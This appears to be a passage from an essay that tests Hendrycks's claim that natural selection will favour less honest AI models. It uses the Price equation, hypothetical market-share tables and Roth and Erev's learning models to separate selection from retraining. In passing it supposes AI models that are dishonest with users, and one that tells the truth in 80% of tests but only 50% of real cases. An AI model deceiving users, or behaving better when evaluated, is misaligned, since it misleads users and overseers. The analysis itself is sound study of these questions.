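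Now suppose that the developers also retrain their models, which raises each model's trait by 0.1. The second term is then 0.1, and average honesty rises by about 0.074, even though the least honest model is growing fastest. An equilibrium analysis that held the models fixed would predict that C takes over and average honesty falls to 0.4. The next table compares that prediction with the first few cycles, if the growth factors stay the same:

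| | Start | After 1 cycle | After 5 cycles | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C's share** | 20% | 26% | 55% | 100% |
| **Average trait, no retraining** | 0.66 | 0.634 | 0.526 | 0.4 |
| **Average trait, retraining adds 0.03 per cycle** | 0.66 | 0.664 | 0.676 | Depends on later retraining |

Modest retraining is enough to cancel five cycles of selection here. Retraining could just as easily add to the effect of selection if dishonest models earned more and developers trained for revenue.

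Hendrycks cites the Price equation to argue, correctly, that natural selection isn't limited to biology. But the equation holds for any growth factors and any changes within types, so we can't predict which way AI values will move just from the fact that it applies to AI. In an appendix, Hendrycks states the conditions for natural selection more exactly, including that types retain their traits without systematic bias. This roughly means that the equation's second term, the change within types, is zero. Deliberate retraining is such a bias, so forecasts for AI need both terms.

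Separating the terms in practice requires something like the control without selection that Pilgrim and colleagues ran. Taken at face value, their control suggests that Claude's rewriting of the instructions could account for about half of the rise in accuracy in the market that punished errors. That fraction is very uncertain, partly because the control replaced almost three times as many agents per round.

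### Predicting the intermediate term

The Price equation describes a change once the growth factors are known, but it doesn't predict how those factors will change later. Predicting this requires a model of how people or systems respond to their payoffs. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev tested models of this kind on laboratory data in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* (1995).

In their basic model, each player gives every option a number called a propensity and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their propensities. After choosing an option, the player adds the payoff to that option's propensity. If two options both start at 10 and the first earns 4, its probability rises from 50% to 58%. If both were at 100, the same payoff would raise the first option's probability only to 51%. Learning therefore slows with experience, and early habits can last a long time.

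Roth and Erev applied such models to three games for which traditional theory makes similarly extreme predictions: the ultimatum game, a game in which several buyers competed to trade with one seller, and a game in which two players contributed in turn to a shared good and only the larger contribution counted. With experience, players approached the traditional equilibrium in the last two games but not in the ultimatum game.

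The models tracked behaviour well in all three games over what Roth and Erev called the intermediate term. Versions of the model differed in their predictions for the very long run but gave similar results over the length of an experiment. Roth and Erev concluded that intermediate-term predictions may matter more than long-run ones for explaining what people do. Gale and colleagues worried that medium-run predictions would depend too much on fine details of learning, and these results are some evidence against that, at least for short experiments with known payoffs.

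### What a forecast needs to know

A forecaster would first need to know how many people use each AI model at the start and how each model behaves. Usage is easier to measure than values. If model A told the truth in 80% of tests but only 50% of real cases, average honesty would be 0.15 lower than the forecaster thought. That error is almost six times the effect of one cycle of selection.

The argument also requires estimates of how growth differs between the actual models on offer. Knowing that dishonesty is sometimes an advantage isn't enough. If C were growing fastest because it was cheap, selection would still lower average honesty, but a price cut by A could reverse the effect in the next cycle. Moderate errors in the growth estimates matter less in this example. If C's growth factor were between 1.2 and 1.8, selection would lower average honesty by 0.013 to 0.037.

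The forecaster also needs to know what developers will change in retraining, including what they will copy from other companies. If C's developer made C less honest by 0.1 and the other two models stayed the same, average honesty would fall by another 0.026, doubling the fall from selection alone. Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers share improvements across lineages, so a trait can spread to models not descended from the one where it began.

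A new competitor doesn't fit either term, because it has no earlier version to compare with. Suppose a fourth model with a trait of 0.3 took 20% of the market after the first cycle, drawing users equally from the other three. Without retraining, average honesty would fall from 0.634 to 0.568, more than twice the drop that selection caused.
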